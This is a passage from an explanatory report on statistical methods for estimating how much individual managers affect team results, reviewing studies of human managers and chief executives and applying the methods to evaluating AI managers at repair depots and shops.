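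A connected set is a group of managers and teams joined by such chains. The analyst can find the sets by drawing a dot for every team and a line between any two teams that have had the same manager. Metcalfe and colleagues imagine a retailer whose managers move between stores on the East Coast of the United States, or between stores on the West Coast, but never from one coast to the other. The analyst can rank the managers on each coast, but a ranking of the whole company would be meaningless, because each coast has its own arbitrary baseline. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm have the same problem as long as Luna and Mona each stay where they are.

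Real records tend to split into many small connected sets. Metcalfe and colleagues found about 890 sets in an American retailer and more than 1,200 in a British one, and most of these contained one store with one manager. The largest British set had 202 managers and 130 stores, but none of the American ones had more than 18 managers. In Fenizia's data, 494 offices formed 276 sets. A company with records on thousands of managers may therefore be able to compare only a few dozen of them with one another.

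### Event studies

An event study shows when results changed, which the two-way model can't do because it gives each manager only one number. The analyst sets each change of manager at time zero and measures every team's result relative to its last period before the change. The analyst then subtracts how much results moved over the same months at similar teams that kept their manager. The averages, plotted period by period, should stay close to zero before the change and move away from it afterwards if the new manager made a difference.

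The analysis has to separate changes to a better manager from changes to a worse one. In the example, team 1 gained 6 from the swap and team 2 lost 6, so the average change is zero even though one manager is clearly better. Metcalfe and colleagues found that incoming store managers were, on average, no better or worse than the people they replaced, so they looked separately at stores that went from a below-median to an above-median manager and at stores that went the other way. Productivity rose in the first group and fell in the second immediately after the change, and the gap kept widening. The pattern was clearer in the British company.

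Fenizia used the size of the change as well as its direction. For each quarter k before or after a takeover, the model is roughly

change in result since the last quarter before the takeover = a_k + b_k × (new manager's score − old manager's score) + error

The scores are the managers' constants from the two-way model. The number a_k measures the effects of any change of manager, such as a few weeks of confusion. The number b_k measures how much more the result changes when the gap between the two managers' scores is wider. b_k should be near zero before the takeover and positive afterwards. The Italian offices showed this pattern, and their productivity settled at its new level one quarter after the new manager arrived.

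The chart could show a jump in results even if all managers were identical, because a manager who is lucky in the first few quarters gets a high score, and those same quarters then appear on the chart as the jump. Fenizia therefore re-estimated the scores for each point on the chart, leaving out that quarter, the takeover quarter and the one before it.

### What researchers have found about human managers

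The studies differ mainly in who moves. Bertrand and Schoar followed executives who moved between large American firms from 1969 to 1999. Just over 500 had spent at least three years in each of two firms, and about 600 firms had employed them. The model included a constant for each firm, year and executive, and measures of each firm's changing circumstances.

After a correction for the number of constants, adding the executives to the model raised the explained share of variation by more than five percentage points for return on assets and by about eleven points for the number of acquisitions. An executive in the top quarter raised a firm's return on assets by about three percentage points, and one in the bottom quarter lowered it by about the same.

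Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether executives behaved similarly at their next firm. If a firm carried one point more debt than expected under an executive, that executive's next firm carried about half a point more. The relationship almost disappeared when they reran the test as if each executive had joined the second firm three years earlier, so the changes didn't begin before the executive arrived. This still doesn't show that the executive caused them, since a board that wants to expand may wait until it has hired somebody who likes expanding. Bertrand and Schoar say that they are not estimating a causal effect and that firms don't choose executives at random.

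*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) estimates bosses' effects from workers who moved between them at a service company. A computer timed each transaction, which produced 5.7 million daily records for 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses between 2006 and 2010. Workers changed boss two or three times a year. If most workers speed up when they join a particular boss's team and slow down when they leave it, that boss gets a high score. So many workers moved that all but 11 of the bosses belonged to one connected set, meaning they were linked, directly or through other bosses, by workers they had shared.

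Lazear and colleagues found that a boss one standard deviation better than average added 4.74 transactions an hour to a team that handled about 100. Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised output more than adding a worker to a team of nine. Workers also left a boss one standard deviation above average at a 12% lower rate.

Fenizia's study covers 851 managers in the Italian agency between 2011 and 2017, about a quarter of whom ran more than one office. An anti-corruption law makes the managers of main offices rotate every five years, which helps because the timing of those moves has little to do with performance. The agency weights each claim by how long it should take, so a six-minute pension task counts for less than a four-hour mortgage assessment. A manager one standard deviation better was associated with 10% more output per worker.

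Most of that gain came from having fewer workers. Six quarters after the arrival of a manager estimated to be 10% better, an office's output was up by 1.7%, which could have been due to chance, and its staff was down by 4.9%. Older employees had retired, and Fenizia suggests this was because the better managers had given these employees' more prestigious and better-paid tasks to other people. The agency's index of speed and accuracy did not get worse. The productivity figure doesn't measure whether this was good management for the employees who left.

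The two retailers that Metcalfe and colleagues studied set prices, products and policies centrally, so company strategy accounts for less of the difference between store managers' results than between executives' results. In the four largest connected sets across the two companies, replacing a manager at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised sales per worker by 22% to 82%. Managers with high scores also used less energy for a given store size and level of sales. The scores were not calculated from energy use, so this is some evidence that they reflect skill.

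Weidmann and colleagues, whose laboratory experiment used random assignment, also fitted the two-way model to sales at 500 grocery stores in one South American country from February 2020 to May 2022. The company rotates store managers mainly to give them experience. Four months after a store received a manager who scored above the average of its existing managers, its sales were 13% higher. These managers were about half a standard deviation above average, so the researchers scaled the figure up to 25% for a full standard deviation, or $4.1 million per store per year.

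A 13% rise is a lot to go with the arrival of one above-average manager, since the stores in the event study already had about six managers each, including assistants. The managers' scores also came from the same sales record that the event study plots, so luck may account for part of the rise. Weidmann and colleagues call the assumptions behind the estimate very demanding.

Other researchers have found much less. In *The Role of Managers in Team Performance*, Berri, Leeds and colleagues tried to separate the effect of basketball coaches from that of their players, and found that most coaches had no statistically significant effect. Janke, Propper and Sadun found that hospital managers had no measurable influence on performance, according to Metcalfe and colleagues. Managers may still differ even when most individual effects are not statistically significant. Fenizia could firmly reject the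 hypothesis that all the Italian managers were the same, but an agency would need much more precise estimates to tell which of two particular managers is better.

### Why the sizes are hard to compare

The studies report their results for different gaps between managers, but it is easy to convert one gap to another. If manager quality follows a normal distribution, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. A gain of 25% per standard deviation is then a gain of 77% between those percentiles, because 1.25^2.56 is 1.77.

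| Study | Managers | Result measured | Size reported | Gain from 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazear and colleagues | Front-line bosses | Transactions per hour | 4.74 on about 100, per standard deviation | about 12% |
| Fenizia | Heads of public offices | Claims per worker | 10% per standard deviation | about 28% |
| Metcalfe and colleagues | Store managers | Sales per worker | 22–82%, 10th to 90th percentile | 22–82% |
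| Weidmann and colleagues | Grocery store managers | Sales per store | 25% per standard deviation | about 77% |
| Bertrand and Schoar | Top executives | Return on assets | 3 points up or down, top or bottom quarter | no equivalent |

The figures in the last column measure different results, so they don't show that grocery managers matter six times as much as the bosses in the service company. About three quarters of the gain in the Italian offices came from having fewer staff. If Fenizia had measured an office's total output, as the grocery study measured a store's total sales, one standard deviation might have been worth 2% or 3% instead of 10%.

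Effects on profit are even harder to convert to a common scale. A firm with $100 million of assets, $100 million of sales and $90 million of costs has a 10% return on assets. An executive who cuts costs by $3 million raises that return by three points, to 13%. Costs have fallen by about 3% and profit has risen by 30%, and neither percentage is directly comparable to a change in sales per worker.

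The managers also had different powers. The bosses in the service company mostly taught and motivated people, and had little say in hiring or task assignments. The Italian managers had little power to hire or dismiss anyone, while executives can buy other companies. Metcalfe and colleagues think their estimates are larger than earlier ones partly because managers have more influence in shops that deal with customers, and partly because sales reflect more of what a manager does.

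Even the standard deviation depends on how the researcher calculates it. Random error makes managers look more different than they are, and studies correct for this differently. Lazear and colleagues obtained standard deviations of 4.74, 4.10 or 3.44 transactions an hour from the same records, depending on the version of the model. The standard deviation also depends on who holds the job. A company that had already dismissed its worst managers would have a smaller one, although management mattered just as much there. The unit makes little sense for AI managers, because a company might use only three configurations. It is clearer to report the difference between two named configurations on the same kind of team.

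Lazear and colleagues also estimate that having a boss at all is worth about 1.75 workers on average, but to do so they have to assume that a boss at the 10th percentile contributes as much as a very good worker, about 12 transactions an hour. The average boss contributes 6 more than that, or 18. If bosses at the 10th percentile contributed nothing, the average boss would contribute only 6, or little more than half a worker.

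### What to log when the manager is software

A name is enough to identify a human manager in the records, but an AI manager needs an identifier for its exact configuration, including its starting memory. If someone edits the instructions every week and each edit counts as a new manager, the statistical model will have fifty constants a year to estimate for one system, with hardly any data on each. The company should still log every version, because an analyst can later combine versions that behave alike but can't separate versions that the log never distinguished.

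Estimating a manager's effect requires more precise dates than human personnel files usually contain. Fenizia had quarterly data, so when a manager changed mid-quarter, she assigned the quarter to whoever had served longer, and she excluded each new manager's first quarter from the model. The records that Lazear and colleagues used list a worker's usual boss even on days when a substitute was in charge. For an AI manager, the substitute is a fallback model or a person that takes over while the main system is offline. A log with the exact time of each handover avoids both problems. It should also record when each job started and finished, because a new manager may get credit for work the old one assigned.

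The log should also list earlier managers. Lazear and colleagues estimate that about 35% of the difference a boss makes to a worker remains after six months under another boss, and 26% after a year. The simple two-way model assumes that all of it disappears on the day the boss changes. If this carryover is as strong with AI managers, a good configuration that follows a bad one will for months look worse than it is.

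Changes in team membership are harder to handle. The team effect is meant to capture what is lasting about a team, but people join and leave, sometimes because of the manager. The retirements in the Italian offices were part of what the better managers did, so adjusting for the size and age of the staff would have removed much of those managers' effect. But if head office transfers four of Northgate's eight technicians, the depot is practically a new team. The log therefore needs to record the date of each arrival and departure and who decided it.

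The log should also include overseers' actions, such as prompts, corrections and overruled decisions. The number of corrections should not be a control in the model, because a bad manager causes corrections. Suppose configurations X and Y both achieve 200 repairs a month, X without help and Y with ten corrections a week. With this overseer in place, the manager effect of X over Y is zero. The corrections are a drawback of using Y, and the company should count them separately.

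### What counts as a move

A human manager usually has to leave one team to join another, but an AI manager can run twenty depots on the same afternoon. The natural way to define a mover is therefore as a configuration recorded with at least two teams, whether at different times or at once. One configuration that runs twenty depots joins them all into a single connected set immediately, which would take a human workforce years.

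But this connects the teams without comparing any managers. If all twenty depots have only ever used configuration X, the model can estimate how the depots differ but not the effect of X. To compare X with Y, at least one depot must have had both, or a chain of other configurations must link the two. If nineteen depots stay with X and one changes to Y, the whole comparison depends on that one depot. With monthly results as variable as Northgate's, and six months of data before and after the change, the standard error of the comparison is about 12 repairs a month. If ten depots change and ten don't, the standard error is about 5.

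With software, a supplier can also replace X with Y at every depot on the same night, which never happens with people. Suppose all twenty depots then improve by 5 repairs a month. The model has one constant for Y and one for each month. Because every depot has Y in every month after the upgrade, the 5 could come from the new configuration or from the season. No amount of data from these depots will separate the two.

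Staggering the upgrade solves this. If ten depots change on 1 June and the rest on 1 July, the company has a month to compare them. If the upgraded depots gain 7 that month and the others gain 3, the estimate for Y is 4. A longer gap would give a better estimate, but even a month is better than upgrading every depot at once.

Twenty copies of one configuration can be treated as one manager or as twenty. They start out identical, but each builds up its own memory as it works. The analyst can estimate one constant for the configuration and a deviation from it for each copy. The deviations show whether experience at different depots has made some copies better than others. If the copies share a memory, a lesson learned at Northgate may also improve repairs at the other depots. Because of this interference, those depots no longer show what would have happened without the lesson.

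The record should also include the number of teams that a system runs at once, because this may affect how well it manages them. Lazear and colleagues measured how a human boss's influence on each worker falls as the team grows. They divided the influence by N^θ, where N is the size of the team. If θ is 0, team size makes no difference, and if θ is 1, doubling the team halves the boss's influence on each worker. They estimated θ at 0.3, so doubling the team reduced that influence by about 19%. An AI manager that runs a separate copy for each depot might lose no influence as depots are added, while one that handles all the depots in a single stream of messages might lose more than a human boss would.

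Overseers can't be copied, so a person who watches one depot closely during a pilot may have twenty to watch a year later. The pilot's results therefore reflect more supervision than the company will be able to provide. If one person always oversees X and another always oversees Y, the analyst can't separate the overseers' influence from the software's. Exchanging the two overseers for a few months would make it possible to estimate a constant for each, as the swap between A and B did for the teams.

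## When do such estimates mistake selection, timing or luck for skill?

The two-way model estimates a manager's effect from how much better than usual their teams do while that manager is in charge. This reflects the manager's skill only if nothing else about the team changed at the same time. But companies rarely move managers at random, and even if they did, chance would make some managers look much better than others.

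### Moves made for a reason

A company can send its best managers to its best teams without biasing its estimates of the managers' effects. The model includes a constant for each team, so it compares each team only with itself, which accounts for this sorting. Moves that respond to something temporary do bias the estimates. For example, if head office knows that Northgate will start a large maintenance contract in March and sends a favourite manager there in February, repairs go up and the increase becomes part of the manager's estimated effect. Fenizia says her Italian estimates allow moves to depend on an office's lasting level, but assume that they don't depend on temporary shocks.

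One way to check is to look at results from before the move. In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein did this with teachers in North Carolina. He tested whether pupils' fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect the progress those pupils had already made in fourth grade. The true effect has to be zero, but the standard models estimated large effects. Schools were evidently assigning pupils to teachers partly according to how they had been doing.

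Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff responded in 2014 by testing whether teachers' scores predict well. They estimated each teacher's effect from other years, then checked how a whole grade's average test score changed when a teacher joined or left. Because they averaged over the grade, it didn't matter which pupils got which teacher. Test scores changed by about 97% of the predicted amount, and chance could explain the 3% shortfall. Rothstein later found that in North Carolina, better teachers tended to arrive at the same time as pupils who already had higher test scores. The two sides still disagree about whether that is bias or a by-product of the method.

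A company can easily run Rothstein's test on AI managers by checking whether next month's configuration predicts this month's repairs. If it does, the company is probably choosing depots that were already changing. The test will miss anything that arrives on the same day as the software, such as Northgate's new vans. This is a serious gap, because a firm modernising a depot may well install an AI manager as part of the same project.

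Companies also decide which pairings to break up, and this distorts estimates of whether better managers run better stores. In the two retailers that Metcalfe and colleagues studied, good managers seemed mostly to run poor stores. The researchers estimate that the companies could raise sales by 2.2% and 6.1% by putting their better managers in their better stores. But they also show that the pattern could be an artefact of which pairings end. Suppose a company keeps a manager in place as long as the manager's quality and the store's quality add up to an acceptable result. A manager who has to leave a very good store is then probably a poor manager, since a good one would easily have met that standard. The two-way model's estimates rely only on managers who move, so they come mainly from pairings that failed.

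This effect can be large. If a company pairs managers and stores at random, and both qualities follow the same normal distribution, the correlation between manager and store quality across the company is zero. If the worse half of the pairs then break up, the correlation among those pairs is about −0.47. A larger sample would not help, because it would contain the same kind of pairs. Firms that drop an AI manager wherever results disappoint will create the same pattern in their records.

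### Recovery after a bad spell

At the British retailer, sales fell steadily in the months before a manager left and recovered soon after a successor arrived. Successors were on average no better than the managers they replaced, so better management does not seem to explain the recovery. Metcalfe and colleagues also found that managers who left the company had scores similar to those of managers who moved to another store. They suggest that some managers may have lost their jobs over declines they could not control.

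Some recovery is likely after any unusually bad spell, because the bad luck that contributed to it seldom lasts. This effect is called regression to the mean. Suppose the lift company has twenty identical depots run by equally good managers. Each depot averages 200 repairs a month, with a standard deviation of 20, the same as Northgate's. After six months, head office replaces the managers of the two worst depots. By chance alone, those two will have averaged about 187 repairs a month, and their expected average for the next six months is 200. Both new managers will seem to have added 13 repairs a month, slightly more than the rise at Northgate under its AI manager.

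The remedy is to compare these depots with others that had an equally bad spell but kept their managers. The comparison stores in the retail study can't serve this purpose, because the researchers chose them using data from at least six months before each change of manager, when sales had not yet started to fall.

How much this matters depends on how quickly employers react to results. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, measured this for politicians, chief executives and sports coaches. On average, 24% of National Football League teams replace their coach each year. A team that wins one standard deviation more games is 13 percentage points less likely to do so the following year. Berry and Fowler found almost no relationship between results and replacement among chief executives of large American companies.

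AI managers are probably closer to the football coaches, since replacing one can be as easy as editing a file. An engineer who rewrites the instructions after every bad week will see an improvement after most of the rewrites, even if none of them has any effect. The log should record why each change was made as well as when, so that an analyst can separate rewrites that followed a bad week from those already scheduled.

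### Managers who suit one team

The two-way model assumes that B is better than A by the same amount on every team. But a manager may suit one team particularly well, which is called a match effect. In the earlier example, two teams swapped managers and B was 6 better than A. Suppose each manager also suits the new team better than the old one by 3. Team 1 now gains 9 from the swap and team 2 loses only 3. The model still puts B ahead by 6, but it attributes the 3 from better matches to a good quarter. If only team 1 had changed manager, the model would have put B ahead by 9.

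Analysts can test for match effects when two teams swap managers. They first remove the period effect, using teams that kept their managers. Without match effects, the team that gets the better manager should then gain as much as the other team loses. If teams tend to gain whichever way the managers move, the company is probably moving people to where they fit.

The fit between a particular worker and firm seems to have a modest effect on wages. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, found that constants for workers and firms together explained roughly 90% of the variation in wages in north-eastern Italy, so fit could explain at most about a tenth. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI managers, but there is reason to expect fit to matter more for them. A configuration that relies on written notes might do well with technicians who write good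 ones and badly with those who don't. If a company keeps it only where it works, its average there will exaggerate what it would achieve elsewhere.

### Too few moves

Suppose each manager's estimated effect depends on a single move and has a standard error of 12 repairs a month, as in the earlier comparison based on one depot. If the managers' true effects have a standard deviation of 5, the estimates will have a standard deviation of √(5² + 12²), or 13. A company that treated 13 as the true standard deviation would think its managers differed more than twice as much as they do. Even if every manager had the same true effect, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 12.

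Economists call this limited-mobility bias. Adding more managers and teams doesn't reduce it unless there are also more moves per team. The bias also makes good managers seem to work with bad teams, even if the company paired them at random. The model divides each result between a manager and a team, so an error that makes the manager look better makes the team look worse.

The remedy is to estimate how much of the spread is noise and subtract it. An older correction assumes that every result is equally noisy. Kline and colleagues instead estimate the noise in each result separately. They remove result i from the data, fit the model to everything else, and use it to predict the missing result. Then

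noise variance of result i = y_i × (y_i − prediction of y_i made without i)

Squaring the prediction error would seem more natural, but the square would also include the error in the prediction itself and would be too large. Multiplying by y_i avoids this, because the prediction comes entirely from other results. A single product can be far off, or even negative, but it is right on average. The corrected spread is

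corrected variance = variance of the estimated constants − Σ B_i × noise variance of result i

where B_i measures how strongly an error in result i spreads the constants apart. A result that provides one of the few links between a team and the rest of the data has a large B_i.

The method works only if the analyst can still estimate every constant after removing any one result. This required excluding firms that depended on a single mover, which removed about half the firms and 30% of the workers in the Italian data. Among the rest, the share of wage variation that seemed to come from firms was 20% with no correction, 16% with the older correction and 13% with the new one. The estimated correlation between worker and firm effects rose from close to zero to 0.28.

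The Italian result is typical. *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2022) applied the correction to data from the United States and four European countries. Most earlier studies had attributed 15% to 25% of the variation in earnings to firms, but the corrected estimates were between 6% and 16%. None of the studies in a prominent 2018 survey of this literature had made any correction.

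A mixed-effects model instead treats the constants as draws from a common distribution. It can use all the data, including firms that depend on a single mover. But *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) points out that it pulls every individual estimate towards the average, which is itself a bias.

A correction also can't supply information that managers' moves between stores don't contain. Metcalfe and colleagues used the older correction, and in their largest British set the variance of the manager constants was still 1.49 times the variance of productivity. For the store constants, the figure was 1.64. The variances could be this large only because the manager and store constants largely cancelled each other out. Either the company very consistently sent good managers to bad stores, or the model didn't separate the effects of managers and stores well. The second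 possibility is a reason for caution about the study's larger estimates of what a good manager is worth.

A firm comparing a few AI configurations has the same problem if hardly any of its depots have used more than one of them.

### How much chance alone produces

In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza asked how large a "CEO effect" would appear if chief executives made no difference. He used data on the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015). Adding a constant for each chief executive explained 17.7% of the variation in return on assets. Fitza then replaced every company's return with a random number and refitted the model, repeating this 100 times. On average, the constants still explained 13.3% of the variation. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation clearly exceeded chance.

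A figure like 13.3% follows almost entirely from the number of constants. Each extra constant can fit a little noise, and on average it explains 1/n of the variation in n random results. Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (2016), using 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. Each company already has a constant, so its first chief executive doesn't add another. That leaves 2,228 extra constants, which should explain 2,228/20,348, or 11%, of the variation, and their random data gave the same figure. It is lower than Fitza's mainly because they left out anyone who had served for only one year.

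Quigley and Graffin object to Fitza's conclusion, and they are right that subtracting the chance figure removes too much. Random data is all noise, but a good part of the variation in the real data is not, so the same constants have less noise to fit. A standard adjustment for the number of constants gave a CEO effect of 13.0% in the real data and 0.0% in the random data. A multilevel model, which is related to the mixed-effects approach, gave 21.8% and 0.1%.

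Quigley and Graffin concede that neither method deals with luck that lasts for a chief executive's whole tenure. A chief executive who takes over just as a predecessor's product succeeds will look good for years, while Mary Barra had the bad luck to inherit a recall of faulty ignition switches at General Motors. Quigley and Graffin expect such luck to cancel out over many chief executives, because it hides as much real skill as it falsely suggests. But it cancels only in the average, and it still makes chief executives look more different from one another than they are. For example, if skill has a standard deviation of 3 and lasting luck, independent of skill, has one of 4, the results will have one of 5. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses.

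Researchers can also check for noise by using a result that the people they are studying cannot influence. Marianne Bitler and co-authors applied standard models of teachers' effects to the heights of pupils in New York City. Teachers appeared to differ in their effect on height nearly as much as in their effect on mathematics and reading. Sorting explained little of this variation, and most of it was noise. A lift company could run the same check by estimating its AI managers' effects on rainfall. If the estimates differ widely between managers, the company should not put much trust in the differences it finds in repairs either.

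### Shuffling the leaders

Berry and Fowler designed a test that allows for lasting luck. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and a run will often fall within one leader's time in office. Their test measures how well leaders' constants fit the results, then measures how well they would fit if the same leaders had served in a different order:

1. Fit a constant for each leader and record R², the share of variation in the results that the constants explain.
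2. Within each company, country or team, shuffle the order of the leaders while keeping each leader's years together and the results where they are.
3. Fit the constants again and record the new R².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles with a higher R² than the real order.

For example, a team might have results of 10, 11 and 16 over three periods, with A managing the first two and B the third. A's constant is then the average of 10 and 11, which is 10.5, B's is 16, and the constants explain 98% of the variation. In the only other order, B has the 10 and A has the 11 and the 16, and the constants explain 40%. The real order fits better, as it should if A and B differ. With only two possible orders, this could easily be chance, but the same pattern across hundreds of teams would not be. If both managers had served for equally long, swapping them would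 leave the periods grouped as before, so both orders would fit equally well and the test could not detect a difference between the managers.

| Leaders and result | R² in real order | Average R² when shuffled | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, economic growth | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.003 |
| US mayors, employment | 0.608 | 0.606 | 0.429 |
| Chief executives, return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.411 |
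| Chief executives, cash holdings | 0.169 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| American football coaches (NFL), wins | 0.350 | 0.318 | 0.015 |
| Basketball coaches (NBA), wins | 0.415 | 0.315 | below 0.001 |

Real mayors explain no more of the variation in their cities' employment than shuffled mayors do, so the 61% they seem to explain is not evidence of skill. Berry and Fowler tested nine outcomes for chief executives and found a significant effect only on cash holdings. Coaches made a difference in all four sports studied (baseball, basketball, American football and ice hockey), and accounted for about 20% to 30% of the variation in most outcomes.

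The finding on chief executives is weaker evidence than it looks. Berry and Fowler measured every result as growth since the previous year. A chief executive who raises the return on assets by three percentage points on arrival and keeps it there produces one year of growth followed by several ordinary years. The test could easily miss this lasting improvement. Careful hiring may also have left few differences between chief executives for the test to find. In the researchers' simulations, the test did not reliably detect leader effects that accounted for only 5% of the variation.

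The finding on basketball coaches is compatible with that of Berri and colleagues, who found no statistically significant effect for most individual coaches. As with the Italian managers, it is easier to show that coaches differ than to show which ones are good. Berry and Fowler simulated football leagues in which all coaches were equally able. In 62% of them, at least one coach had a first season as good as the best in the league's real history. No real coach had a record clearly better than luck could explain until his fifth season. *Leader Value Added*, a study of national leaders, similarly finds that average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless as a measure of the leader's contribution.

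Buyers of AI managers should remember those simulated leagues when a supplier presents its most successful customer, because the best of a hundred depots will have an impressive first year even if the software does nothing. The shuffling test will often suit AI managers, because logs record the exact dates of every configuration. But if a supplier releases a new version on the first of every month, each version runs at a depot for equally long, so shuffling the versions within that depot doesn't change the fit.

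### Departures that nobody chose

Shuffling cannot rule out that a company changed its manager because something else was changing too. Some departures avoid this problem because nobody chose when they happened. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who had died in office from illness or accident, finding 57 such deaths in 130 countries since 1945. They compared economic growth in the leader's last two years with growth in the successor's first two. In autocracies, but not in democracies, growth changed by more than it usually does from one two-year period to the next.

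Berry and Fowler point out that a sudden death is disruptive in itself. Other researchers found that annual growth was 0.2 percentage points lower over the five years after an unexpected change of leader. Replacing leaders at random should raise growth as often as it lowers it, so the disruption probably caused the drop. Even so, the shuffling test and the analysis of deaths produce almost the same estimate, that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

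In a 2020 study, Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon looked at Danish companies whose chief executives had gone into hospital. The companies kept the same chief executive, so the results don't reflect a board's decision to replace someone or how well a new executive suited the company. Profitability suffered during these absences, but not in the same way when other senior executives were in hospital. This is good evidence that having the chief executive at work matters, but it doesn't show how much better or worse another chief executive would have been.

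In 2013, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce challenged Bertrand and Schoar's conclusion that executives carry a personal style from firm to firm. If executives do, a company's policies should shift noticeably whenever one replaces another. Fee and colleagues found large shifts after departures that the board had chosen, but no unusual shifts after other departures, such as deaths. This fits the explanation that boards hire executives to carry out changes the boards already want. The shifts were larger where the board had more candidates to choose from, so style may still matter as something boards look for.

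A company that buys an AI manager is often in the same position as those boards. If it installs the software to cut costs, costs may fall because management is determined to cut them. A different configuration, or a human with the same orders, might have cut them as much.

### Upgrades, copies and outages

A supplier's upgrade resembles an unchosen departure, because the customer doesn't pick the date. But if the upgrade reaches every team on the same night, its effect is still mixed with the effects of anything else that changed around then, and adding teams doesn't help. Suppose weather and demand move all the depots' monthly repairs up or down together, with a standard deviation of 6. With twenty depots, the noise particular to each one adds about 4.5 to the uncertainty of a month's average. With five hundred, it adds less than 1, but the shared variation is still 6.

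If the upgrade isn't staggered, the company needs a comparison group of depots that did not get the new version, perhaps because people manage them or because they use another supplier. If repairs rise by 5 at the upgraded depots and by 3 at the others, the estimated effect of the upgrade is 2, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Daily records can also help measure effects that appear at once, such as faster assignment of jobs, because seasonal changes are usually gradual. They can't help with training or maintenance, whose effects take months to show.

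Running many copies of one model also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. If one model runs five hundred shops, the company can learn very precisely how that model performs in shops like those, but it has observed only one model. With five hundred human managers, it could at least see how much managers vary. Suppose a single shop gives an estimate of the model's effect on monthly sales with a standard error of 12%, and the true effects of different models have a standard deviation of 5%. If the shops' errors are independent, the average over five hundred shops has a standard error of about 0.5%. The next model could still easily be 5% better or worse, and the company can't tell which from the five hundred shops.

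Shared errors matter even more for safety. If five hundred independent managers each worked for a year without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate would be 3/500, or 0.6%. Copies of one model are not independent, since a situation that confuses one will probably confuse the others. When the errors of any two shops have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent shops that n shops are worth:

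n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between shops is 0.1, 500 shops provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. Ten clean records give an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. This calculation is rough, because correlation is an awkward measure for rare events, but it shows that even a weak correlation can make hundreds of clean records much less reassuring. In replays of Luna's hiring decision, all 21 runs recommended the same doubtful candidate, which suggests that even different models can share a mistake.

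For AI managers, outages are the closest equivalent to a human manager's stay in hospital. When a supplier's servers fail, or a regulator forces a model off the market, teams lose their manager for reasons unrelated to their performance. An analyst can compare their results with those of teams whose manager kept running. The difference estimates the AI manager's effect relative to what the teams had instead, which may be an older model, a person or no manager at all.

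The comparison can mislead if an outage also stops AI workers built on the same model, or the software that technicians use to look up parts, because the resulting losses would all be attributed to the manager's absence. Servers sometimes fail because demand is high, which may also be when the teams are busiest. A team can carry on for a few hours with the tasks it already has, so a short outage makes the manager look less useful than it is. A long withdrawal shows more of the manager's effect, but it also gives the company time to reorganise the work or bring in extra staff, so the withdrawal is no longer the only change. An outage that hits five hundred shops on one afternoon is still a single event, so if it falls on the day of a transport strike, the large number of shops does not help to separate the two effects.

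## What does randomly assigning managers to teams show?

An analyst using company records has to ask why the company changed the manager when it did, but a laboratory researcher can assign managers to teams at random. In a study published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026, Weidmann and colleagues did this with 555 people at the University of Essex in England, giving each manager four teams in turn. Random assignment meant that no manager could expect better workers than any other, and that nothing like Northgate's new vans could arrive together with a particular manager. But some managers still got better teams by luck, and four teams are not many to average over.

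### The Essex experiment

Everyone first took three short tests alone, on number patterns, shapes and word analogies. Then 186 people became managers and 369 became workers, and they kept those roles for the whole session. In each of four rounds, every manager led two randomly assigned workers for about fifteen minutes. The rounds produced usable results for 728 teams.

The teams solved the same three kinds of problem, and each kind formed a module with its own score. A right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost half a point. The manager and the two other members each worked at their own computer. The manager decided who worked on which module and could move people at any time during the eight minutes. The team's score was the score of its weakest module, so a team with 14, 12 and 5 scored 5. If the score had been a simple total, one very quick member could have made up for the others,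 and the manager would have had little to do after the first assignment.

Managers could see their team's score but not which module it came from, so they had to keep asking workers, who could see the score of the module they were working on. Managers also had to keep people working without offering them money, because workers earned a flat fee and only managers earned a bonus for results.

Some teams do well because their members are good at the problems. To remove this advantage, Weidmann and colleagues predicted each team's score from its members' solo tests:

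G_g = γ_M × X_M + γ_W × X_W + ε_g

G_g is the score of team g, measured in standard deviations above or below the average for that round. X_M is the manager's solo score and X_W is the workers'. The estimated weights were 0.21 for the manager and 0.27 for the workers, so a team with an average manager and workers one standard deviation above average has a predicted score of 0.27. The residual ε_g is the team's actual score minus its predicted score. If this team scored 0.50, its residual would be 0.23.

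The next step averages the residuals of the k teams that manager i led:

â_i = (1/k) × Σ ε_g

If a manager's four residuals are 0.23, −0.40, 0.75 and 0.62, the average is 0.30. That figure mixes the manager's contribution with luck, so a third equation separates the two:

ε_gi = a_i + e_gi

Here a_i is manager i's true effect, which stays the same from team to team and has standard deviation s_a across managers. The term e_gi captures everything that differs between one manager's teams and has variance s_e². The estimate of s_a depends on how alike each manager's four results are. If managers made no difference, the results of two teams with the same manager would be no more alike than those of any other two teams.

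The estimate of s_a was 0.22, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 version of the study. This means that a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, close to the 0.27 from having better workers. To test whether chance could easily produce an estimate this large, the researchers shuffled people between teams 5,000 times by computer, and only about 3% of the shuffles gave a larger one. Without the adjustment for solo scores, the manager effect was 0.28.

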